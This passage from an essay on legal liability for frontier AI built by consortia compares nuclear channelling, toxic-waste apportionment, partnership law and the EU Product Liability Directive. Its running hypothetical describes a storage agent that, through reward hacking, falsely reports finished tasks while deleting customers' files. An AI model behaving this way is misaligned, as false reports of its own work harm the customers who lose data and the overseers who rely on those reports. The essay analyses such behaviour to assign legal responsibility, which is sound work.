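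Neither legislature provided for several firms training one model together. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to a joint run, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing that the person used, and neither company used enough by itself. A court might attribute the whole run to both companies or to whichever initiated it, or it might find that no company qualifies. The revenue test has a similar gap. It combines the revenues of affiliates, meaning firms under common control, but not those of independent partners. Four companies with revenues of $400 million each could therefore build a frontier model together without any of them owing the heavier duties.

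Both states leave it to the attorney general to seek penalties, and neither law gives victims a new right to claim damages from a developer.

### How nuclear law makes the operator answer

Nuclear law shows how one party can answer to victims as well. It uses channelling, a rule that sends all claims to one named party, whoever was at fault. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly western European states, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for the damage from an accident there even if it did nothing wrong. Victims cannot sue anyone else. If a valve fails because the manufacturer cast it badly, victims still claim from the operator, which must hold insurance or other financial security to cover such claims. The operator can recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract expressly allows it. It can also recover from an individual who caused the damage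 on purpose.

Lawyers call this legal channelling, because the law itself removes everyone else's liability. The convention's drafters said they wanted to spare victims and courts long disputes over which of many companies had caused an accident. They also wanted to keep every supplier from having to buy separate insurance against the same disaster, since insurers could offer only limited cover and it would go further in one policy.

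The United States reached a similar result through a different method, economic channelling, in which many parties may be liable but one pays. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can still sue the valve manufacturer, but the operator's financial protection must cover anyone who may be liable for the accident, including the manufacturer.

American operators also help pay for one another's accidents. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, in yearly instalments. Together the two sources come to about $16 billion. The operators pay into this pool only after an accident, so it costs them little in a normal year, but each has a financial interest in the safety of the others' plants. A pool like this would be one answer to the objection that a small coordinator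 can't pay if it is the consortium's lead. But it would need many more members than the frontier AI industry now has, since a catastrophe could ruin several of the industry's few companies at once.

Suppliers had pressed hard for this protection. In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers such as Westinghouse told Congress that they could not risk the whole company for a small line of business. American exporters made similar demands in Europe. A data supplier or cloud company that was asked to join an AI consortium might have the same concern, because its fee would be small compared with the damage the finished model could do.

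A supplier nobody can sue may take less care. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan's channelling law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, solely liable. Japanese courts dismissed a suit by thousands of people against the reactor makers General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, and TEPCO could not meet the claims without enormous state support. The case shows how completely channelling can protect suppliers, and that an operator's unlimited liability is worth only as much as the operator can pay. It does not show that the law made the manufacturers careless.

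### Applying channelling to frontier AI

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar regime for frontier AI. A model's developer would be solely liable for catastrophes, whether or not it was at fault, up to a cap set by law. The developer would also have to buy insurance, because a company has little financial reason to prevent damage it could never pay for. Trout expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work by modelling the risks, monitoring developers and advising them on how to prevent losses, as they do in the nuclear industry.

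The regime would apply only to what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so. The storage agent's deletions would almost certainly not qualify, so ordinary law would still govern the customers' claims. A more basic difficulty is that Trout would channel liability to "the developer", and a consortium has several. Nuclear law can name the operator because one organisation holds the licence and runs the plant. To channel liability for a jointly built model, a legislature would first have to require the partners to name a lead, or adopt something like the Commission's presumption that the coordinator is the provider.

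Some losses would be too large for any insurer to cover. A second paper by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the state cover them and charge developers a compulsory fee in proportion to their risk. The state would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. A developer could lower its fee by reducing the risks the experts had identified. In a consortium, the lead's yearly bill would depend partly on its partners' work, so it would have a reason to press them for improvements long before any accident. But the scheme is untested and relies on experts being able to roughly quantify risks with almost no record of losses.

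### Whether the lead can control its partners

Defenders of a single lead argue that it can use contracts to keep the other partners from relaxing. The lead can make audits a condition of joining, withhold payment for poor work, and demand an indemnity for losses that a partner causes. The partners then have as much reason to be careful as before, but they owe money to the lead rather than to thousands of strangers. The start-up in the example would have to show the cloud company its graders' instructions, and would owe it a share of the damages if those instructions turned out to be carelessly written.

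India's experience suggests that a lead organisation's ability to hold its suppliers liable depends on how much each side needs the other. In 2010 India's parliament gave nuclear operators a right to recover damages from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and in December 2025 parliament removed that right in the hope of attracting them. A start-up that coordinates a consortium and rents its computing from a much larger cloud company would be in a similar position to the Indian operators. It could ask for audits and an indemnity, but the cloud company could refuse and find another customer.

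NVIDIA is in a much stronger position, because the coalition trains on its cloud service. If NVIDIA demanded to see how a smaller member had prepared its data, that member would find it hard to refuse. Mistral would have more room to bargain, because it can train a large model without that service.

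## The view that each partner should answer for its own stage

A coordinator with little bargaining power may have to pay for mistakes it could not prevent, because its larger partners can refuse its audits. Under the alternative view, each partner answers only for its own stage. The corresponding rule on damages is several liability, under which each wrongdoer owes the victim only its own share.

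Suppose the storage agent's customers lose $10 million and a court attributes 2 percent of the harm to the university's forum posts. Under several liability, the university owes $200,000. If the customers could claim the full $10 million from any of the four makers, a research group might lose its entire budget because of rewards it hadn't seen and a target it didn't set.

The main argument for this view is fairness. The university controlled what went into the dataset but had no way to supervise the start-up's graders. Like channelling, the rule protects a small supplier from ruinous claims over other firms' mistakes, but it still makes the supplier pay for its own carelessness, so the supplier has a reason to be careful.

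Reed and colleagues suggest that a partner's share of responsibility should depend on its contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. But they don't fully adopt the stage-by-stage view, since they would keep the regulated firm that uses the system as the primary responsible party and add duties for the firms that supplied it.

### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the fullest argument for dividing responsibility by stage of production. He starts from the technical point that no machine-learning system can begin to learn until a person has specified what it should optimise. Other people then choose the data, the setting and the instructions. Hilbert sorts these choices into five layers, which apply to the storage agent as follows.

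| Layer | What people decide | The storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | The cloud company trained the base model to predict text; the start-up rewarded reports of finished tasks |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | The university chose the forum posts; the start-up's graders read only the reports |
| 2. Deployment | Purpose, permissions and safeguards | The telephone company let the agent delete customers' files |
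| 3. Use | Particular instructions | The telephone company set the target for freed space |
| 4. Duty of care | Watching for harm and correcting it | The telephone company trusted the agent's reports for weeks |

Hilbert thinks a party can answer for harm it did not intend, depending on how specific its intention was. The maker of a die that can land only one way knows what the buyer will roll, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developers shaped the odds. They therefore answer for those odds, including the rare bad results they knew about or should have known about.

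This applies to alignment failures too. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its makers never wanted. Hilbert thinks this behaviour results from human choices interacting with a training environment, and that it increases the responsibility of whoever set the goal. A foreseeable risk of this kind of harm is enough to make them responsible.

A court would then consider attribution, causation and apportionment for each party. For attribution, it would ask whether the decision was the party's own and what the party knew or should have known. For causation, it would ask whether the decision contributed to the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. For apportionment, it would use those answers to set the party's share of responsibility.

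In the example, the university and the cloud company would again get small shares or none, and the start-up and the telephone company would bear most of the responsibility. One judge might assign 55 percent to the start-up, 40 percent to the telephone company and 5 percent to the other two together. Another might swap the first two figures. Hilbert's method could not show that either judge was wrong, because it has no unit for measuring how far an intention shaped an output.

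Hilbert answers that courts have always divided fault by rule, without needing a precise probability for each party. The American scheme for radiation exposure, for example, pays a claim once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. This approach works for a judge who has all the evidence, but it is less helpful to a university that wants to know, before joining a consortium, how much it could lose.

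Hilbert also makes an exception that may apply to most cases. Where several parties' choices jointly produced a harm that nobody can cleanly divide among them, he accepts joint and several liability, under which the victim may claim full damages from any one of them. The agent's false reports are a clear example, because the posts, the rewards and the target produced them in combination.

### Toxic waste in the courts

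For cases with several suppliers, Hilbert first suggests borrowing from the "Superfund" statute of 1980, the American law on toxic-waste sites. He describes each contributor as liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. Courts generally start from a harsher rule, joint and several liability, under which one contributor may have to pay for the whole clean-up unless it proves that the harm is divisible.

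The best precedent for the stage-by-stage view is Justice Stevens's opinion in *Burlington N. & Santa Fe Ry. Co. v. United States* (2009). The chemical distributor Brown & Bryant had contaminated its site at Arvin, California, part of which it leased from two railroad companies. It went out of business, and the clean-up had cost the public more than $8 million by 1998, according to the EPA's *Case Summary*. The federal and state governments sued the railroads and Shell, which had sold pesticides to the distributor.

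The trial court calculated the railroads' share by multiplying three fractions. The railroads owned about a fifth of the land, the distributor had leased their parcel for a little under half of the site's working life, and the two chemicals that mattered on that parcel accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. This gave roughly 6 percent, which the court raised to 9 percent to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted that figure, although nobody could say exactly how much had leaked from the railroads' parcel. It held that Shell was not liable at all, because Shell knew that deliveries caused small spills but had not meant to dispose of anything and had taken steps to reduce the spills. A data supplier might find that encouraging, but the ruling depended on what it means to "arrange" for disposal under the statute.

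CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, explained that the government had to bear the distributor's share of the cost because the distributor was bankrupt. The railroads paid 9 percent and Shell paid nothing, which left more than $7 million for the public to pay.

The decision turned out to be only a small shift away from joint and several liability. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) called it a "stark shift", but five years later another law firm, Gordon Rees, noted that few courts had found a harm divisible. In *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco Metals* (Gould, 2018), a federal appeals court rejected the divisibility defence of Teck, a metals company that had dumped several million tons of industrial waste into the Columbia River. Teck had to show that the harm could in theory be divided and that the evidence gave a reasonable basis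 for dividing it. According to Roberts, in *Ninth Circuit Creates New Challenge for Divisibility in Complex CERCLA Sites*, Teck failed because it had not accounted for all the harm at the site.

That requirement would be very awkward for a consortium member. To pay only for its own part, it would first have to describe the whole harm, including the contributions of partners whose work it may know little about. A model also has no obvious equivalent of acres and years. The university's posts might make up a thousandth of the training data and still be the source of the agent's excuse about duplicates. Unless investigators can trace the behaviour to a stage, a court that followed toxic-waste law would probably make each liable partner pay the full cost. Hilbert's model therefore supports several liability only for a partner with unusually good evidence, though it gives every partner a strong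 reason to keep records.

### Google and the Character.AI case

One American court has considered when a contributor of underlying technology may be liable for another company's product. Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the start-up's app, Character.AI.

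Google did not run the app. Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model while they worked at Google, and that Google had refused to release one of their earlier models, LaMDA, citing the company's safety policies. She also alleged that Google later supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* proceed on two theories, one of which was that Google had made a component. A component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development and had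 been closely involved in making it work. The court noted that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to what Google had published.

The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge thought Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference of knowledge. Google had also tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs, so they were more than a routine service open to anyone.

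At that stage of a case, a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true. Google disputed them, telling Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic. Hilbert counts the case among four landmarks, but he is not a neutral observer. He thanks Bergman in his article and discloses that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

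The allegations never went to trial. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

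So no jury decided whether Google's contribution was defective, and no court decided what share of the damages it should bear. The trial judge's ruling on the motion to dismiss does not bind other courts, but it gives upstream firms less reason to assume that their distance from the finished product will end a lawsuit early.

The component theory only partly fits the stage-by-stage view. It makes a firm answer for defects in its own component, but a firm that helped with the integration may have to answer for the whole product, and consortium members integrate their work deliberately. If the cloud company's engineers had helped the start-up build the agent around the base model, a court applying the Florida test could hold the cloud company liable for how the agent and the model worked together. A university that had only put its dataset online would be much less likely to be held liable.

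### How developers pass duties along

Making each partner responsible only for its own stage could also encourage people to stop looking beyond it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners across four continents, including company employees, university researchers and open-source contributors. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job, usually at another point in the chain.

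Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, dividing software into self-contained parts that developers can use without knowing how they work inside. The interviewees seemed to place responsibility elsewhere, wherever they worked in the chain. One developer near the start compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who built translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead much closer to the users, at a company making virtual-reality products for defence clients, was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

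The sample was small, and the researchers found part of it through existing contacts and referrals. All but one of the interviewees were men. The interviews show what developers believe but don't measure how often those beliefs lead to harm. Some interviewees did look beyond their own stage. One team removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it easy to adapt the tool to identify people.

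A defender of the stage-by-stage view could add that several of these developers ignored ethical questions because nobody had made it their job to consider them. One said he had no time set aside for it in a normal week. If the start-up had to pay for faults in its own training, its managers would presumably give somebody time to consider these questions.

This reply works for faults within a stage, but an alignment failure may arise from how the stages interact, as the agent's false reports did. If each partner answers only for its own stage, none has a duty to test how the stages work together. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each participant plausibly blame the others.

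### Written duties at each handover

The partners can close some of these gaps by writing duties for the moments when work changes hands. Widder and Nafus suggest that model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, could travel with it from firm to firm, each adding what it knows. Contracts could back them up, and customers could make a habit of asking suppliers hard questions, as buyers of physical goods already do. In the example, the contract between the start-up and the telephone company might include a clause like this:

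> The start-up shall state how it rewarded the agent, what its graders could not see, and which kinds of system it has never tested the agent on. Before allowing the agent to delete customers' files, the telephone company shall run it for two weeks on copies and compare every report with the disks. If any report does not match the disks, the telephone company shall tell all partners within a day and shall withhold permission to delete until the start-up explains the difference.

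The start-up would have had to disclose that its graders never saw a disk, and the telephone company would have had to inspect one. The telephone company's duty is more valuable because it concerns the result. Comparing reports with disks can expose a false report whether the habit of false reporting came from the posts, the rewards or the target, so nobody has to predict how the stages will interact. If the telephone company skipped this check, its fault would be easy to prove.

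A clause like this covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and an agent that behaved well for two weeks could still lie in the third week. The partners owe these duties to one another, so customers might not be able to enforce them, although a breach would be useful evidence in the customers' own claims.

Documentation can also become a formality. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees saw model cards as a chore, and one team had given its first card to a contractor. A student working on cancer detection did not know enough about X-ray machines to judge the limits of his dataset, and better documentation would not have solved that. There is also little evidence that such measures work. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring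 their effects.

Somebody must also decide which partner writes what. Widder and Nafus think this takes a person with the authority to step outside any single module, probably a manager. Four independent organisations have no common manager, so they would have to give that authority to a coordinator or exercise it together. Whoever held it would answer for more than one stage.

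## The view that all partners should answer together

If the four makers of the storage agent cannot agree on which stage produced the false reports, a customer who has lost her photographs has little chance of finding out. Under several liability, she could recover from each maker only the share of her loss that she could prove it was responsible for. Joint and several liability would let her claim the whole loss from any one maker at fault, and those at fault would then divide the cost among themselves.

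The main argument for making all the partners answer together is that they chose one another. Each could have asked about the others' methods, negotiated terms or walked away. The customers chose only a telephone company, and most of them had probably never heard of the other three makers. The partners also all hoped to gain from the finished agent, whichever part of it they made, so it seems fair that they should share its losses. They also hold nearly all the evidence. The start-up has its graders' instructions, the cloud company has the checkpoints and the telephone company has the logs.

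This argument is weakest for the university. If it supplied data under a research grant and had no say in who deployed the agent, it made fewer of the decisions and gained less than the other partners.

Joint and several liability determines only how much a party owes once it is liable, so it would not by itself make the university pay. If the university did nothing wrong, a customer who proves that the start-up was careless cannot collect damages from the university. Making every partner liable requires an additional rule, like the one in partnership law, under which membership of the group is enough.

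### When a consortium is a partnership despite its contract

Business partners are liable for wrongs that any of them commits in the ordinary course of the business, so consortium agreements commonly state that the members are not partners. Such a clause is evidence of the members' intent, but it is not decisive. In *Adam v Newbigging* (1888), Lord Halsbury said that if a partnership exists in substance, the parties' wording will not stop a court from recognising it.

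Sharing profits is usually the most important sign of a partnership. If the four makers split the agent's profits and ran the project through a joint committee, a court could well find that they were partners, whatever their contract said. If the telephone company paid the others fixed fees, each would be running its own business. Sharing only costs or gross revenue is not normally enough. Oil companies that develop a field together rely on this distinction. Their agreements usually let each company sell its own share of the oil, so there is no common profit to divide. The Nemotron Coalition may have similar protection, since it plans to publish its model openly and each member can build its own products on it.

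A Texas case shows how much money can depend on whether companies are partners. In 2011 two pipeline companies, Energy Transfer and Enterprise, explored a joint project under documents stating that neither was bound until both boards had approved a contract. They marketed the pipeline to customers together, but Enterprise then left and built one with another company. A jury found that the two had become partners, and the trial court's judgment exceeded $500 million. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that no partnership had existed, because the companies had agreed on conditions for forming one and had not met them. The ruling is less helpful to a consortium facing a claim from an injured customer, because the customer, unlike the two pipeline companies, signed no such agreement.

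Some American courts also recognise a looser relationship called a joint enterprise, in which each member answers for the others' negligence. The usual test requires an agreement among the members, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose, and an equal right to direct the work. In *Texas Department of Transportation v. Able* (2000), the Texas Supreme Court held the state's transport department responsible for the negligence of Houston's transit authority because the two ran a motorway lane together. Two years later, in *St. Joseph Hospital v. Wolff*, the court refused to hold a hospital responsible for a trainee surgeon's work at another institution because the two institutions lacked the required shared financial interest.

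Under the requirement of equal control, a member of an AI consortium that bargains for a say over safety may also take on liability for its partners' mistakes. If NVIDIA alone decides whether to release the coalition's model, the other members can argue that they had no equal right to direct the work. They would lose that argument if every member had an equal vote on release.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

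In the EU, customers will soon be able to claim against several makers without showing that they were partners. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 requires a manufacturer to compensate people for damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer took every care. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, come close to describing an alignment failure. Under them, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. The start-up could not avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the agent to make false reports.

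Online storage is software that customers use over the internet, and the telephone company sells it under its own name, so the company is probably the manufacturer of the finished product. The agent and the base model would then be components. The manufacturer of a finished product answers for any defective component that it built in or allowed others to build in. The customers could therefore claim from the telephone company without knowing which part had failed.

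They could also claim from the maker of a component, but only if a defect in that component made the whole product defective. If the telephone company and the start-up are both liable for the same damage, they are liable jointly and severally. The cloud company would reply that its base model had no defect. A component maker also escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by the product's manufacturer. The university could argue that it supplied no component, because the directive does not treat information as a product. So the directive makes partners answer together only if each is liable.

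#### What customers must prove

Customers normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If they first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the start-up to disclose relevant evidence, such as its graders' instructions. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
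- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the customers establish a defect that typically causes the kind of damage they suffered, the court presumes that it caused their damage. If the product is complex and they still face excessive difficulty proving their case after disclosure, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

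Defendants also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep this defence, including Germany, while Finland's draft leaves it out. It would be weak for the start-up, since concealment and evasion of constraints are known hazards of AI agents.

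#### Damage and open source

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. A customer could recover the cost of restoring her family photographs, but she would normally have suffered no material loss if she could download them again for free. A wedding photographer could not claim for a client's pictures, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves either. So if a bank made bad loans because it relied on misleading output from a consortium's model, it would need another legal route.

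The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the original makers are not. This could protect university researchers who publish a model for others to study. It is much less certain to protect the Nemotron Coalition, because a free product can still be commercial under the directive, and NVIDIA sells the chips and cloud services on which people run such models. Januschewsky (2026) tentatively takes a similar view of free tools that a company offers on its website in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software businesses in Austria.

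### Which countries have passed the new law

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a recent correction moved this date forward by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether software counted as a product under it. NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027, so the new rules would apply to it if it falls outside the open-source exemption.

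Each country has to put the directive into national law. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Others are late or nearly late. Januschewsky found that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had consulted on a draft but not sent a bill to parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee supported a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, over three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and France had not published a draft.

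These delays matter because a directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law does. A customer in a country that has not yet implemented the directive would have to rely on the old law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

### The commercial and technological unit

An earlier European proposal came closer to making a whole consortium answer. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. It describes a smart home in which an alarm fails during a burglary, and the owner cannot tell whether the fault lay in the alarm, the control hub or the software platform that linked them.

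The group proposed that companies should be jointly and severally liable if they cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide different elements of one "commercial and technological unit". The victim would have to show that at least one element had caused the damage in a way that makes somebody liable, but would not have to show which one. To decide whether the elements formed a unit, a court would consider whether the companies marketed them together, how much they depended on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination was.

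An AI consortium fits this description very well. The start-up built its agent on the cloud company's base model and for the telephone company's storage, under a contract that all the partners had signed. A court might hesitate to hold the cloud company liable if hundreds of other firms used the same base model, and might hesitate even more over the university if anybody could download its dataset. But a customer would no longer lose her claim just because nobody could separate the effects of the rewards from those of the forum posts in the model's weights.

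The Commission did not include the rule on units in either of the directives it proposed in September 2022, the new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it did not expect agreement on it.

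The argument has since revived. Soares (2026) reported in October, in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, that the Commission had defended the withdrawal after lawmakers called for the proposal's return. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree with one another about the issue. Bringing back the 2022 text unchanged would not restore the expert group's rule, and without that rule a narrow gap remains. Under the Product Liability Directive, a customer who cannot say which component failed can still claim from the manufacturer of the finished product. But if that manufacturer is insolvent, she needs evidence against a particular component maker, even if only enough to raise a presumption.

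### Two waste plants and a river

English law could make some partners answer together without new legislation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

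Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects existing principles of contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs) to govern most cases. Contract would settle much of the storage agent case, because the customers have a contract with the telephone company and the partners' own agreement would largely decide how they share the loss. The customers have no contract with the cloud company or the start-up, so they would normally have to prove negligence in a claim against either.

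To win a negligence claim, a claimant must usually show that the damage would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Under this test, every defendant can escape liability, as they would in the case of the poisoned lake. The final statement therefore discusses an exception called material contribution to damage, which Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* explains with the taskforce's example. Two waste plants, one with only human staff and the other using an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold.

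If the river's threshold is 100 units and each plant discharges 60, neither could have crossed it alone, so both are liable under the ordinary test. If each discharges 120, either plant can correctly argue that the river would have crossed the threshold without it. The exception prevents both from escaping liability on that ground. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives two conditions for using the exception: there must be several wrongdoers, and the damage would not have happened but for what they did collectively.

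The storage agent can meet both conditions. Suppose again that any two of the forum posts, the start-up's rewards and the telephone company's target were enough to produce the false reports. Neither company could have prevented the reports by being careful alone, but if both had been careful, the posts would not have been enough to produce them. If both companies were careless, a court could therefore hold each of them liable, normally for the full amount if it could not divide the damage. The university would not be liable, because it did nothing wrong. The cloud company probably would not be liable either, since the taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee.

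Mills & Reeve distinguish this exception from the rule in *Fairchild*, which the taskforce also discusses. In that case, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. No one could establish scientifically whose asbestos was responsible, and the House of Lords held that an employer could be liable for having materially increased the risk. In 2006, in *Barker v Corus*, the judges limited each employer's liability to its own share of that risk. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within three months, because many of the employers and their insurers no longer existed and victims would not have been fully compensated. Judges have been reluctant to extend *Fairchild* far beyond asbestos, so a customer who could show only that the start-up had made false reports more likely would run a considerable risk of losing.

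### States that launch together

International law has a much blunter rule for spacecraft. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if the state was not at fault. If two or more states launch an object together, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured state may claim full compensation from any of them.

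The convention also defines participation broadly. A state takes part in a launch if it carries it out or pays another state to do so, even if it only provides the territory or launch site. A similar rule for AI would include the cloud company because the training ran in its data centre. The launching states may agree on how to divide the cost, and a state that has paid may claim from the others, but no such agreement reduces what the injured state can claim.

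This is nearly the pure form of the view that all partners should answer together, since joining the launch is enough to make a state liable. States have hardly tested it. The best-known claim arose in 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. Only one state had launched the satellite, so nobody had to apply the joint rule. States can also divide the costs afterwards more easily than a start-up and a university could, because they have treasuries and permanent diplomatic relations.

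### When the richest partner pays

The usual complaint about joint and several liability is that victims pursue whoever has the most money. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was injured on a go-kart ride at Disney World when her fiancé drove into her. The jury put 85 percent of the fault on him, 14 percent on her and 1 percent on Disney. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment requiring Disney to pay 86 percent of the damages, which covered the fiancé's share as well as its own. Many American states, including Florida, have since restricted the rule. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless it bears more than half the responsibility.

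Defenders reply that the payer can bring a contribution claim. Suppose the storage agent's customers collect their $10 million from the cloud company, and a court puts 55 percent of the responsibility on the start-up, 40 percent on the telephone company, 3 percent on the cloud company and 2 percent on the university. The cloud company can then claim $5.5 million from the start-up, $4 million from the telephone company and $200,000 from the university, so it ends up paying $300,000, the same as under several liability. It has to pay the full amount first and hire lawyers to recover the rest, but a large company can bear that more easily than a customer can.

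The reply fails if another partner cannot pay, and it can fail even when every partner is solvent. In England, a party can generally recover a contribution only from someone also liable to the victim for the same damage. If the university owed the customers nothing, the cloud company would recover nothing from it, however much the forum posts had contributed. A partner may also have given up its claim in advance. The Product Liability Directive lets small software firms agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not pursue them for the cost of a defective component. If the start-up was small enough and had obtained such a promise, the telephone company would have to pay the start-up's $5.5 million share as well as its own. Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because ordinary contract law already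 allows such promises.

Even with a valid claim, the cloud company has to show what the other partners did. The directive's presumptions exist to help injured people, so the company may not be able to use them against the start-up. It would then have to use records that the start-up holds to show how far the agent learned to lie from the rewards rather than from the base model. The partners therefore still have to answer a question that the customers no longer face.

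## The view that the consortium itself should answer

The cloud company would not have to ask the start-up for records if the four makers of the storage agent had moved the whole project into a jointly owned company. That company would employ the engineers, own the model, and hold the forum posts, checkpoints and logs. It would deal with customers and regulators, and pay claims from its own funds and insurance. This is compatible with EU law, since the Commission accepts that a consortium itself may be a model's provider.

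A joint company could hire people to test the agent as a whole, which none of the four makers had a duty to do. If an inquiry found that nobody had compared the agent's reports with the disks, the company could also reform itself by replacing the manager in charge and adopting a stricter release rule, which would bind future staff. The company would also outlast its members. If the start-up closed a year after release, its engineers would take their knowledge of the graders to other jobs, but the joint company would still have the graders' instructions and somebody paid to answer questions about them.

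A consortium that exists only as a contract has no staff or bank account of its own, and in most legal systems nobody can sue it. The partners would therefore have to set up an organisation before anyone could hold it to account. Even then, a sceptic may doubt that blaming the organisation means anything more than blaming the people inside it.

### How a group can decide what most of its members reject

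The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents. In their account, an agent acts on its beliefs to pursue its aims. A group can do this if its members organise it to form consistent views and act on them. List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that a group's "view" is only shorthand for what most of its members think.

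Suppose three partners must decide whether to release a model. Their agreement allows release only if the model has passed its tests and has adequate safeguards.

| | Tests passed? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner B | Yes | No | No |
| Partner C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

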